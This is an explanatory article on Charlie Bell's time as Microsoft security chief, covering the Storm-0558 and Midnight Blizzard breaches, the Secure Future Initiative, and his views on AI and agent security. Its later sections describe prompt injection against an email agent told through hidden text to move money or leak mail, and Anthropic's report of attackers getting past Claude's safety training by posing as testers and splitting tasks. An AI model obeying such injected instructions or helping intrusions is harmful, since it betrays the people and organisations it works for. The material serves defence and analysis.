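# Charlie Bell on AI-enabled cyber threats and Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

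## Charlie Bell's career and the two breaches that shaped his job

Charlie Bell is an American software engineer who helped build Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and led Microsoft's security organisation from October 2021 to February 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) that Hayete Gallot was replacing Bell, who was moving to a role in engineering quality. Bell's views on security matter mainly because of his job as security chief. Governments and companies around the world keep their email on Microsoft's systems, and two state-backed groups broke into those systems during his tenure. He then led the company's response, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), while speaking publicly about how AI would help attackers and defenders.

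Bell began his career writing software for space shuttles and later managed transaction systems at Oracle, according to his Microsoft biography, *Charlie Bell*. In 1996 he founded Server Technologies Group, which made software for online commerce. Amazon bought the company two years later, and Bell joined Amazon. From 2006 he ran the services side of AWS, including product definition, pricing and software development, and he was once a prime candidate to lead all of AWS, according to CRN's *AWS Veteran Charlie Bell Takes Microsoft Cybersecurity Role*. Amazon gave that job to Adam Selipsky in 2021, and Bell left after 23 years at the company.

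Bell explained his move to Microsoft in an interview for investors, published as Microsoft's *Barclays Global Tech Conference* (2024). He said that running a cloud had shown him security getting worse. He thought AWS was the wrong place to work on the problem because much of it sits above the infrastructure, in identity systems and office workers' software. Endicott reported in *Former Amazon cloud exec will oversee new security division at Microsoft* that Microsoft created a post for him, reporting to Nadella. He started on 11 October 2021, after a dispute over his non-compete agreement with Amazon, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

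The new organisation had about 10,000 positions, more than 5% of Microsoft's workforce. GeekWire reported in early 2022 that the organisation's main purpose was to develop security products and services for customers, while groups inside the product teams remained responsible for the security of Microsoft's individual products. But the chief information security officer and the head of Microsoft's identity group reported to Bell, so he also had a role in Microsoft's own security. Security was by then a business with revenue of over $15 billion a year, which some critics disliked. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, complained that customers had to pay a premium for security features. McLaughlin reported in *A Former Amazonian Hits Bumps in Push to Make Microsoft More Secure* that Bell also met some resistance inside the company to changing its approach.

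### How a cloud service decides whom to let in

When someone signs in to a cloud service such as email, an identity system checks who they are and issues an access token, a digital pass that identifies the user and specifies what they may open. The identity system signs the token with a private signing key. The service checks the signature against the matching public key and accepts any token that passes. Anyone who obtains the private key can therefore forge tokens in other people's names, as Microsoft (2023) explained in its technical analysis of the first breach.

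A tenant is one organisation's separate area within a cloud service. Multifactor authentication protects the sign-in to a tenant by requiring a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The phishing-resistant kind uses a proof that a fake website cannot capture and reuse, such as a hardware key. Neither kind protects against a forged token, because an attacker can use the token without signing in.

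Least privilege means giving a person, program or agent only the access its task requires, so that an intruder who takes over one account gains little. Zero Trust combines that rule with two others: assume a breach has already happened, and verify every request wherever it comes from. Bell told the investors that a company should always assume a breach because one has probably happened.

### Storm-0558

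The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account of the first breach. The Board, since disbanded, was a US government body of officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The intruders were a China-based espionage group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 and now calls Antique Typhoon.

The breach started with a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, and planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft's identity system for businesses replaced signing keys automatically, but engineers still replaced the consumer keys by hand. Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 after a major outage linked to that manual process. It had no alert for keys that were too old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023, by which time Storm-0558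 had a copy.

A consumer key should have opened only consumer accounts. But in 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both kinds of account at one shared address, because customers wanted applications that worked with both. The code library it gave developers checked whether a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was valid for that kind of account. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the mail system's developers moved to the shared address in 2022, wrongly assumed that the library did both checks, and added none of their own. Exchange Online, the email service for organisations, therefore accepted a token signed with a consumer key. A separate design flaw let the intruders exchange one token for new ones, and they used scripts to download messages and attachments.

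The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the group could use the key and the validation flaw together to open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The group chose a narrow set of targets, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft had based the date on logs normally kept for 30 days.

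Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, whose analysts noticed odd access to mailboxes on 15 June and reported it the next day. The analysts had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of every access to mailbox items. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, knew of no other log that would have exposed the activity, according to CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023). Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a premium licence, the practice Miller had complained about a year earlier. The Commerce Department had no such licence, and Microsoft had not collected the older records for it, so the department could not fully reconstruct what the intruders had done in its mailboxes.

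At first Microsoft's investigators assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices. According to Microsoft, they recognised the forgery on 26 June; on 27 June the company stopped business webmail from accepting tokens signed with the stolen key, and on 29 June it finished replacing the key. Bell later told investors that the company had patched the Storm-0558 attack within hours, and offered it as an example of how quickly a cloud provider can act. That is fair if measured from when Microsoft understood the attack, but the block came 11 days after the State Department's report.

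### Bell's post of 11 July 2023

Bell announced the breach in Microsoft's *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity* (2023). He wrote that a China-based group had accessed the email of about 25 organisations, including government agencies, and a small number of related personal accounts. The Board later counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. According to Bell, the group gained access from 15 May by forging tokens with an "acquired" consumer signing key, and Microsoft began investigating on 16 June after a customer reported information. He also wrote that "the accountability starts right here at Microsoft."

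The post did not explain why a consumer key could open business email. It probably left this out because of its audience, not to conceal it, since Microsoft (2023) published a companion post for technical readers the same day that disclosed a "token validation issue" and acknowledged that each kind of key should work only in its own system. Neither post explained how the group had obtained the key. That omission was more serious for customers, because they could not judge whether the same thing might happen again.

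### Midnight Blizzard

The second breach began in late November 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft launched SFI. The attacker was Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The group got in by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords against many accounts. It kept the number of attempts low and routed them through home internet connections to avoid notice. According to Microsoft's fuller account of 25 January 2024, one guess worked on an account in an old test tenant that had no multifactor authentication.

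The test account gave the intruders access to an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications, made a new user account to approve them, and then used the old application to give the new ones a role with access to mailboxes across the company. Multifactor authentication would have made the first step much harder, and least privilege would have kept the intruders inside the test tenant. Microsoft noted that its current policy would require multifactor authentication on any such tenant set up today, but the policy had not covered the old one.

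Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later. Microsoft (2024) reported that Midnight Blizzard had taken emails and attachments from members of the senior leadership and from cybersecurity and legal staff, and that it was at first looking for what Microsoft knew about the group. It also said the attack was "not the result of a vulnerability in Microsoft products or services". That is accurate but incomplete, because the weakness was in how Microsoft had set up and neglected its own accounts.

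In January Microsoft had no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had reached source code, but by 8 March it had found that the group was using information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft (2024) also reported that the group had increased some of its attacks, such as password sprays, as much as tenfold in February. Some of the stolen messages contained passwords or similar secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. In April CISA (2024) ordered federal civilian agencies to go through their stolen correspondence with the company and reset any compromised credentials.

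### The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings

By then the Cyber Safety Review Board had finished its review of Storm-0558, which it dated 20 March 2024 and published in April. It had taken evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, the State and Commerce Departments, and the rival cloud providers AWS, Google and Oracle. Participation was voluntary, and the Board wrote that Microsoft had cooperated fully.

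The Board's central finding was that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It argued that Microsoft had missed several chances to prevent it. The 2016 key would no longer have worked by 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys or had built an alert for old ones. If Microsoft had caught the validation flaw, the stolen key would not have given access to any government department's mailbox. If its systems had looked for tokens that did not match how Microsoft generated them, it could probably have detected the forgeries without a customer's help. The Board also faulted Microsoft over a 2021 intrusion, in which Storm-0558 entered the corporate network through the laptop of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought the year before. The Board concluded from these failures, and from the Midnight Blizzard breach, which was outside its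 remit, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

The case that the breach was preventable rests partly on comparisons with other cloud providers. Google told the Board that it relied as far as possible on tokens it records in a database when issuing them, so a forged token has no matching entry. AWS, where Bell had spent 15 years, described a system in which each signed request authorises only one specific action, so there is no general-purpose pass to steal. Both companies compete with Microsoft, and their descriptions came from briefings rather than audits. But the finding does not depend on them, because Microsoft's own business system already replaced its keys automatically.

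Bell's responsibility for this is less clear. The missed retirement date and the intrusion through the engineer's laptop both came before he arrived in October 2021. The mail system's faulty move to the shared key address came in 2022, and the consumer system still had no automatic key replacement more than a year and a half into his tenure. The Board addressed its demands to Bell's superiors, Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors. It wanted them to publish a plan for security reform with specific timelines, hold senior officers accountable for it, and consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved.

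Those were the first of 25 recommendations, many addressed to the whole industry. The Board urged cloud providers to replace keys automatically and often, store them in isolated systems, and limit what any one key can open, in some cases to a single customer. It wanted them to supply security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also asked CISA to check every year which of these practices the major providers followed, and to publish the results.

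The Board was also troubled by Microsoft's public account of how it lost the key. On 6 September 2023 the company announced that it had finished its technical investigation. It wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, and that the automatic snapshot of the crash, known as a crash dump, had wrongly included the key. Staff had then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where, according to the post, Storm-0558 had most probably found it through the engineer's account. Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, and admitted to the Board in November that the post was inaccurate. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed the cause was known could not properly assess their own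 risk. Microsoft's handling of the post is hard to reconcile with Bell's remark that the company is "really transparent" about weaknesses in its cloud, although he was speaking of published vulnerabilities.

In the corrected post, Microsoft kept a looser version of the theory as its "leading hypothesis", which was that mistakes by staff had let the key leave its protected environment. The company had pursued 46 hypotheses in all and had proved none of them by the time the Board finished its work. In an April 2025 progress report on SFI, Microsoft described new protections for its signing keys and wrote that they help close off the routes "that we suspect the actor used".

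## What Bell's Secure Future Initiative set out to change

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative on 2 November 2023, almost four months after it disclosed the Storm-0558 breach and five months before the Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings. Bell set out the engineering plan in a memo to staff, which Microsoft published the same day. He signed it with Rajesh Jha, who ran the company's office software and devices business, and Scott Guthrie, who ran its cloud and AI business. Their support mattered because their teams built most of the products Bell wanted to change.

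The memo aimed to change how Microsoft develops software, strengthen its identity systems, and halve the time it takes to mitigate vulnerabilities in its cloud.

### The November 2023 memo

Since 2004 Microsoft's engineers had followed the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices for designing, writing and testing software. The memo called for a "dynamic" version, in which automated checks would run continuously and change as new kinds of attack appeared. Microsoft would automate more of its threat modelling, the process of working out how an attacker could misuse a system so that engineers can change the design. It would also run CodeQL, a tool from its subsidiary GitHub, on all its commercial products. CodeQL searches source code for patterns that often cause vulnerabilities.

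The memo also promised wider use of memory-safe languages such as Rust and C#. In older languages such as C, a programming mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory the program should not touch, and sometimes take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes, so engineers do not have to find them one at a time.

Because secure code is little help if someone configures it badly, Microsoft planned to apply 99 baseline security controls to its internal tenants automatically and to correct settings that no longer met the standard. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that this was an admission that Microsoft had not already done so. Later that month, Midnight Blizzard got in through an unprotected test tenant, the kind of gap that automatic defaults are meant to close.

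For identity, the memo required teams across Microsoft to use standard code libraries instead of writing their own sign-in checks. The libraries support token binding, which ties a token to a particular device or session so that a thief cannot use a copy elsewhere. They also support continuous access evaluation, which lets a service end a user's access as soon as the account looks compromised, without waiting for the token to expire. Microsoft would move its signing keys into specialised hardware and replace the keys automatically.

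The third aim was to give attackers less time to use a vulnerability after someone found it. Bell and his colleagues planned to cut mitigation time by 50%, but gave neither a starting figure nor a deadline, so outsiders could not check the result. They also opposed using non-disclosure agreements to keep outside researchers quiet about vulnerabilities.

### How the measures would have hindered Storm-0558

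Storm-0558 had to obtain a signing key, use it years after its planned retirement, and get Microsoft's mail system to accept forged tokens. The identity measures would have made each step harder.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates signing keys and keeps them inside. Other systems send it data to sign and receive a signature, but never the key. Microsoft planned to combine HSMs with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it. Paul Schnackenburg, an IT consultant, explained in Virtualization Review's *A Look at Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* (2024) that this would prevent keys from leaking through a snapshot of a crashed system. A malicious or coerced employee also couldn't copy a key, because people would not create or distribute them.

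This design would probably have prevented the theft if, as Microsoft suspects but has not proved, staff mistakes let the key leave its protected environment. But an HSM cannot stop an intruder who takes over a system with permission to request signatures. HSMs are also hard to use in an identity system spread across many data centres. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be practical at some scales, but still wanted providers to isolate their keys.

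Automatic rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful. Schnackenburg reported that Microsoft planned to replace its keys every 30 days, which its director of identity security, Alex Weinert, described as a compromise between security and performance. If Storm-0558 stole the key in 2021, a 30-day limit would have made it useless long before the attack in 2023. Rotation gives much less protection against a thief who uses a new key immediately.

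Partitioning limits how many customers each key covers. Microsoft had used a single key to sign tokens for all its consumer customers. If it had partitioned its keys, the group would have needed several of them to reach the same victims. The November memo did not include this measure. Bell added it in May 2024, after the Board had recommended it, but did not specify how many customers one key would cover.

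Standard validation would have stopped the group from using a consumer key on business email. The mail system's developers had assumed that Microsoft's library checked whether a key was valid for the type of account. By September 2023 Microsoft had updated the library to do so automatically, and the memo would make such libraries compulsory. That check would have protected the government departments but not the 503 personal accounts, for which the stolen key was valid.

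Stateful validation, the method of recording issued tokens that Google had described to the Board, could have protected both kinds of account. Bell also added this in May 2024. The Board had recommended it but noted that it does not work for other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system. Smith (2024) described another safeguard in his written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*. Microsoft was adding proprietary data to its tokens and checking for it wherever a service validated one. A forged token might lack that data and set off an alarm, although the Board warned that a skilled attacker could learn to copy the data.

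The argument for the programme depends on using these measures together, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the next. The Board recommended all of them and found that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the breach. Each was already used by at least one major cloud provider, so Microsoft was partly catching up.

### Brad Smith's announcement and the first reactions

When the initiative launched, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, presented it to the public in *A new world of security*, which described three pillars: AI-based defence, better software engineering, and stronger international norms. Bell's memo covered the engineering. Smith wanted to use AI to look for attacks among the 65 trillion signals Microsoft received each day. He also wanted governments to promise not to plant vulnerabilities in the networks of essential services such as water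 and medical care, and to recognise cloud services as critical infrastructure with protection under international law.

Early critics mostly preferred Bell's part of the initiative. Uren (2023), in *Microsoft Should Look to the Past for Its Security Future*, called the engineering goals the most promising part of it and doubted that new norms would change how attackers behave. Techzine's *Microsoft wants to improve its security but thinks politicians should do more* complained that the launch seemed to focus mainly on holding politicians accountable. Schnackenburg was reassured that the Storm-0558 attack could not happen again in the same way, but he wondered what other weaknesses remained, since Microsoft's own red team had apparently missed this one.

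Uren also disputed Smith's explanation that Microsoft launched the initiative because attacks were growing in speed, scale and sophistication. Uren thought Microsoft needed reform because its products were too vulnerable and its culture undervalued security. Neither Smith's post nor Bell's memo named Storm-0558, but in June 2024 Smith told Congress that Microsoft had launched the initiative because of shortcomings it found after that breach, which supports Uren's reading.

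Several critics asked whether Microsoft was repeating itself. In January 2002, after a series of damaging worms, co-founder Bill Gates launched a campaign called Trustworthy Computing. He told staff that it was their highest priority and that they should choose security over new features. Uren thought security improved for a while afterwards. He found the 2023 messages weaker because Microsoft did not identify anything it would give up. Schnackenburg similarly complained that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, was absent from the launch.

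Foley (2023), in *It's high time for another sweeping Microsoft security initiative. Or is it?*, quoted two analysts at Directions on Microsoft, an advisory firm. Michael Cherry asked why the company needed a new initiative if it had never stopped following the old one, and suspected that the race to release products had weakened its discipline. Rob Helm saw a commercial motive, arguing that Gates had acted because security problems were slowing PC sales and that similar problems might now be holding back the cloud business.

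CRN's *5 Big Microsoft Changes Meant To Improve Its Security* quoted Bell as citing Gates's warning that customers would not use products they could not trust. According to Microsoft's transcript, Bell told investors in December 2024 that he thought this effort was different because the company was deliberately going back to fix its older systems, whereas in the past it had gradually added new protections to them. The difference is relevant because both breaches exploited old systems.

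### The May 2024 expansion

On 3 May 2024, the month after the Board published its review, Bell announced a much larger programme in Microsoft's *Security above all else*. The programme had three principles. "Secure by design" meant considering security first when designing a product, and "secure by default" meant that protections would be on from the start and not optional. "Secure operations" meant continually improving controls and monitoring as threats changed.

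Bell divided the work into six pillars. The table matches some of their commitments with failures in the two breaches.

| Pillar | Selected commitments | Related failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and secrets | Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for 100% of user accounts; stateful validation for 100% of identity tokens; automatic key rotation | Storm-0558's forged tokens; Midnight Blizzard's guessed password |
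| Tenants and production systems | Removal of unused and outdated systems; least privilege for 100% of applications and users | Midnight Blizzard's route from a test tenant to corporate email |
| Networks | Isolation and segmentation of 100% of production networks | None directly; intended to limit how far any intruder can spread |
| Engineering systems | Zero Trust and least privilege for 100% of access to source code | Midnight Blizzard's access to source code |
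| Monitoring and detection | Storage of 100% of security logs for at least two years, with six months of "appropriate" logs available to customers | Missing records of the key theft and of activity in victims' mailboxes |
| Response and remediation | Faster mitigation of serious cloud vulnerabilities; more accurate public communication | The uncorrected account of how Microsoft lost its key |

Bell later explained the thinking behind the pillars to the same investors. He cited John Lambert, who ran Microsoft's threat intelligence, for the idea that defenders work through lists while attackers think in graphs. An attacker sees a network of connected accounts, devices and applications, and looks for a path through it, as Midnight Blizzard did. Bell wanted to keep "clipping the connections" until only the ones the business needed were left. An attacker needs only one open path, which helps explain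 why so many of the targets were 100%.

The May post added stateful validation, partitioned keys, network isolation, the removal of old systems and a minimum period for keeping logs, none of which the November memo had included. But it did not mention CodeQL, memory-safe languages or AI, and it promised to reduce mitigation time without repeating the 50% target. These omissions do not show that Microsoft had abandoned those plans, but they made the earlier promises harder to follow.

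Bell wrote that the new goals aligned with all 16 of the Board's recommendations that applied to Microsoft: four addressed to the company and 12 to cloud providers in general. Smith told Congress that Microsoft was acting on all 16 and had added 18 objectives of its own. The measures for keys and tokens follow the Board's advice closely. Some of the other commitments were narrower:

- The Board wanted a public plan with specific timelines. Bell's post had many numerical targets but no completion dates.
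- The Board wanted providers to list every vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue, even those that customers did not need to fix themselves. Bell promised more detail on serious cloud vulnerabilities that Microsoft had already published there.

TechTarget's *Microsoft touts expansion of Secure Future Initiative* (2024) interpreted the expansion as a response to the Board and other critics. Vasu Jakkal, a Microsoft vice president, told the publication that the company would publish its roadmap every quarter. She also promised that Microsoft would communicate more carefully, after Alex Stamos of the rival security firm SentinelOne accused it of using a post about Midnight Blizzard to sell its products.

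### Making staff and executives accountable

The Board knew about the initiative when it wrote its report, but thought that Nadella and Microsoft's board of directors should oversee it directly. On the day of Bell's May post, Nadella told staff in *Prioritizing security above all else* to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority. He wrote that this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features or support for older systems. This answered the complaints about his absence and those that Microsoft had not said what it would sacrifice. Gates had told staff nearly the same thing in 2002, and the Board had just concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from Gates's approach.

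Microsoft also changed its management structure. Deputy chief information security officers would work inside the product groups, assess risks there, and answer to the company's chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy. Senior executives would review progress every week and the board every quarter. Bell told investors that in most companies the security chief ends up "begging the business units to do something", and that the deputies gave security a place in each group's decisions. A technical expert owned each pillar and reported to a business leader. The owner of the network pillar, for example, worked under Guthrie. Smith told Congress that Nadella had personally taken overall responsibility for security. According to Smith, the work occupied the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers.

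Bell's post had promised to base part of senior executives' pay on security. Smith gave the details in a June letter to Congress, which GeekWire reported. From 1 July, a committee of Microsoft's board would base one-third of the individual performance element of each senior leader's bonus on their cybersecurity work. GeekWire also questioned why, if security came first, Microsoft had gone ahead with Recall, a Windows feature that saves images of a user's screen. The company had changed Recall on 7 June over security concerns, five weeks after Nadella's memo.

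Smith also said that security would count towards every employee's annual bonus and compensation, according to Neowin's *Microsoft now says employees will be graded on their cybersecurity contributions*. On 5 August Kathleen Hogan, the chief people officer, told staff that security was now a "core priority" and that they would have to discuss it in their performance reviews. GeekWire reported that Microsoft did not say how much this could affect an employee's pay.

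Nadella asked the board to reduce his 2024 cash bonus to reflect his accountability for security. The board cut it from $10.66 million to $5.2 million, Fortune (2024) reported. His total pay still rose 63% to $79 million, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's 2024 Pay Reaches $79M, Up 63% YOY*. The cut was equal to about 7% of that total.

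## Bell on AI in attack and defence, and on securing AI agents

Bell had been talking about AI since his first year at Microsoft, though his May 2024 plan did not mention it. At first he saw it as an answer to a shortage of defenders. In September 2022 he told Bloomberg, in *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Looks to AI to Fight Hackers*, that there weren't enough people in the world to solve the security problem and that AI was "really the way out". At that year's GeekWire Summit, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft cybersecurity chief Charlie Bell lays out strategies to fight growing threat*, he added that a cloud provider records so much ordinary activity that it knows what normal looks like, and that attackers have to do something unusual to cause harm.

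Large language models made Bell more confident. He told investors in December 2024 that he had recognised a turning point when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showed GPT-4 to Microsoft's leaders at Bill Gates's house. In The CyberWire's August 2023 podcast *Microsoft EVP Charlie Bell on the Future of Security*, he said he thought such models suited security work because human experts specialise in networks, email or identity, while attackers move between all of them. An AI system, he said, could query the records from each area and combine the results faster than a team of specialists.

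Microsoft built this idea into Security Copilot, an assistant that combines GPT-4 with the company's own security model and threat intelligence. Bell said at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2023 that it could do at machine speed what would take a person hours, according to BizTech's *Microsoft Ignite 2023* (2023). He cited two studies at the 2024 conference, according to a Microsoft transcript (2024). In the first, a controlled study, IT administrators who used the assistant were 30% faster and 35% more accurate at tasks such as troubleshooting. In the second, security teams resolved incidents 30% faster.

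Bell also cited a survey by the research firm Forrester in which decision makers reported 17% fewer breaches. That figure combined results they had seen with results they expected, so it is weak evidence that the product prevents breaches. He gave a more concrete example from the response to Midnight Blizzard, when Microsoft used generative AI tools from its research labs to find exposed credentials before the intruders could use them.

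Bell expected AI to favour defenders. In August 2023 Brad Zelnick, a Deutsche Bank analyst, pointed out that attackers were using it too. Bell replied that attackers lacked the defenders' data, according to the transcript in Microsoft's *Deutsche Bank Technology Conference* (2023). Attackers see only the parts of a system they have reached, while its owner can see all of it.

This is a real advantage, but only weeks earlier Microsoft had failed to use it. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 first, although Microsoft had far more data.

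In December 2024 Bell told investors that a sales leader had made a deepfake of him from a short video and played it at a company event. The fake Bell praised the sales leader and asked him to click on a link. Attackers were already using language models to write phishing emails tailored to the recipient, but Bell expected a bigger change as the models became better at reasoning. A human intruder has to work out by hand that an account opens a development system, that an application there has privileges, and that the same privileges exist in the live system. Bell thought a model would be able to do this automatically, which would make break-ins much less laborious. The route he described was close to the one Midnight Blizzard had taken.

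### The "double agents" essay

Bell had also recognised early that attackers would target AI systems. In the August 2023 podcast he warned that anyone who could get into a model's stream of text could manipulate it, and that AI agents would make this "a whole new world". AI agents are AI systems that act with some independence, for example by reading files or sending messages. The Secure Future Initiative memo that November treated AI mainly as a tool for writing and repairing software. On 5 November 2025, Bell made agents his main subject in the Microsoft essay *Beware of double agents*.

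Bell uses "double agent" to mean an AI agent that works for its owner but can also end up working for an attacker. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing authority the outsider lacks. Bell worried that companies would give agents broad access for good reasons, and that attackers would then use that access to leak data.

Language models are especially easy to confuse because they do not firmly separate instructions from data. Conventional software usually does, so a payroll program treats whatever someone types into the name field as a name. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the document it is working on as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material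 the model will read.

Bell compared AI agents with business software in HatchWorks' *Beware of Double Agents*, a podcast released on 3 February 2026, the month he left the security job. Nobody can ask a company's SAP software to write cheques to a personal bank account, he said, but someone who knows how can ask an agent to do it. An attacker might also get an agent to combine two abilities that are harmless separately and that nobody had thought of using together.

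He thought that "shadow agents", which nobody has approved or which no longer have an owner, increased the risk. Companies had faced a similar problem when employees began using their own phones and laptops for work, because security teams could not protect devices they did not know about.

Bell called his solution Agentic Zero Trust. It applies the rules of Zero Trust to agents. He divided it into Containment and Alignment, terms he took from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had used them in his book *The Coming Wave*.

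Containment means limiting an agent's access to what its role requires and monitoring everything it does. Bell wrote that Microsoft would not let an agent run unless the company could monitor it. Alignment means keeping an agent to its approved purpose by choosing a model trained to resist manipulation and adding protective instructions to its prompts. AI researchers usually use the word more broadly, to mean making an AI system's goals match what people want.

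Bell also wanted every agent to have its own identity, like an employee's badge, and a named person accountable for it. The identity lets a company trace actions to a particular agent and withdraw its access. He advised companies to document each agent's purpose, because monitoring can detect that an agent has strayed from its purpose only if that purpose is recorded. He also recommended training staff and giving them approved places to experiment, which should give them less reason to build agents in secret.

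Bell presented both Containment and Alignment as familiar Zero Trust principles, but only Containment fits that description well. Zero Trust assumes that any part of a system may already be compromised, while Alignment depends on the model behaving as intended. Alignment can make an attack less likely to succeed, but it is a poor reason to give an agent more access.

### An email agent reads a hostile message

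In the HatchWorks podcast, Bell imagined a chief financial officer who builds an agent to process and file emails. If the agent can also send replies and make payments, an attacker could email an ordinary-looking question about an invoice, with hidden instructions to transfer money to a certain account. The executive does not have to open the message or click on anything, because the agent reads it as part of its normal work. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack.

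Least privilege would stop the transfer. The agent doesn't need access to payments to file email, so the company would not have given it that access, and the attack would fail even if the model obeyed the hidden text. But the agent still has to read email, and perhaps send it, so the attacker could instead tell it to forward confidential messages. The company could require the executive to approve every message to an outside address, but this would remove some of the benefit of having an agent.

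Monitoring might catch the forwarding, since a sudden batch of messages to an unknown address is easy to spot. A system that holds suspicious messages for review could prevent the leak. An alert alone would come too late to prevent it, but the company could still cut off the agent and work out what it had sent. Monitoring would probably miss a less obvious attack, such as an instruction to file the bank's fraud warnings in a folder the executive never opens, because filing messages is part of the agent's job.

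A resistant model might ignore all these instructions because they came from a stranger's email. Of the three defences, only this one has a good chance of stopping the misfiled warnings. But it will sometimes fail, and an attacker can easily send many emails. If a model resisted 99% of hostile messages, an attacker who sent 100 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent.

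Bell's answer was to combine defences, so that an attacker has only a small chance of getting past all of them. That chance is higher if the same trick works on more than one defence. A message that looks like a routine request could get past both the model and the monitor, especially if the monitor is another language model reading the same text. Permissions do not have this weakness, because they do not depend on how anyone interprets the message.

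### How much training and monitoring can do

Bell wrote in the essay that companies must use only agents trained to resist corruption. Three months later he told HatchWorks that people had broken every language model so far, and concluded, "You have to contain it." The two statements are compatible if training makes attacks succeed less often and permissions limit the damage when they do succeed. Permissions matter more for actions with serious consequences, such as payments.

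A case from the same month as the essay supports this view. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. The group got around this training by pretending to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. This was the kind of social engineering that Bell had in mind, though it was not prompt injection, because the attackers were Claude's users and did not need to hide instructions in someone else's data.

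The case also shows how difficult monitoring is. Anthropic could see the requests to its own model, but the sustained activity triggered detection only after the group had launched its campaign. Each task looked legitimate by itself, so a monitor would have had to recognise the pattern across many of them. At its peak the group made several requests a second, far too many for people to read. Bell accepted that monitoring agents on this scale would require AI.

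An ordinary company may not know which agents it has. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that some agents have their own login details while others work through an employee's account, so a company may not be able to tell from a log whether a person or a program took an action. Bell's rule that unmonitored agents may not run was therefore more a goal than a description of what companies could do. He admitted to HatchWorks that any real organisation would find agents with no recorded purpose or known owner. He advised giving each one an identifier as soon as someone found it, then investigating what it did and removing any that nobody would take responsibility for.

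A large organisation can probably log what its approved agents do if they all run on systems it controls. Judging whether each action was proper is much harder, and the logs will not cover agents the organisation does not know about. It makes sense to start with agents that can move money, read confidential data or change live systems.

Bell's advice also suited Microsoft's business. He cited the research firm IDC's forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, and told HatchWorks that the figure might be too low. According to a note at the end of his essay, Microsoft had sponsored the research. On 18 November 2025, less than two weeks after the essay, the company launched Agent 365, a dashboard that shows administrators which agents are on their network and what each can access. Microsoft used the same forecast in a presentation about the product.

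Microsoft sells both AI agents and the controls for securing them. Charles Lamanna, who ran its business applications and agents, told Axios that agents were "the most gullible entity that you'll ever meet". Customers had already complained that Microsoft sold flawed software and then charged for protection. When Bloomberg put this to Bell in 2022, he replied that vulnerabilities were inevitable. His advice on agents is still sound, since companies can apply least privilege with any supplier's tools. Agent 365 also covers agents from other suppliers. But the IDC forecast is not independent evidence of how urgently companies need such products.

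### AI-run attacks since Bell's forecast

The campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025 closely matched what Bell had told investors nine months earlier. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords or deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a vulnerability and writing code to exploit it, and its human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

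Once inside, Claude tested stolen credentials on one system after another to find out what each could access. Bell had expected models to take over this laborious process. Claude also mapped the victims' internal networks, which weakens his argument that defenders have a data advantage. Attackers still start out knowing less about a system than its owner does, but AI can help them catch up quickly.

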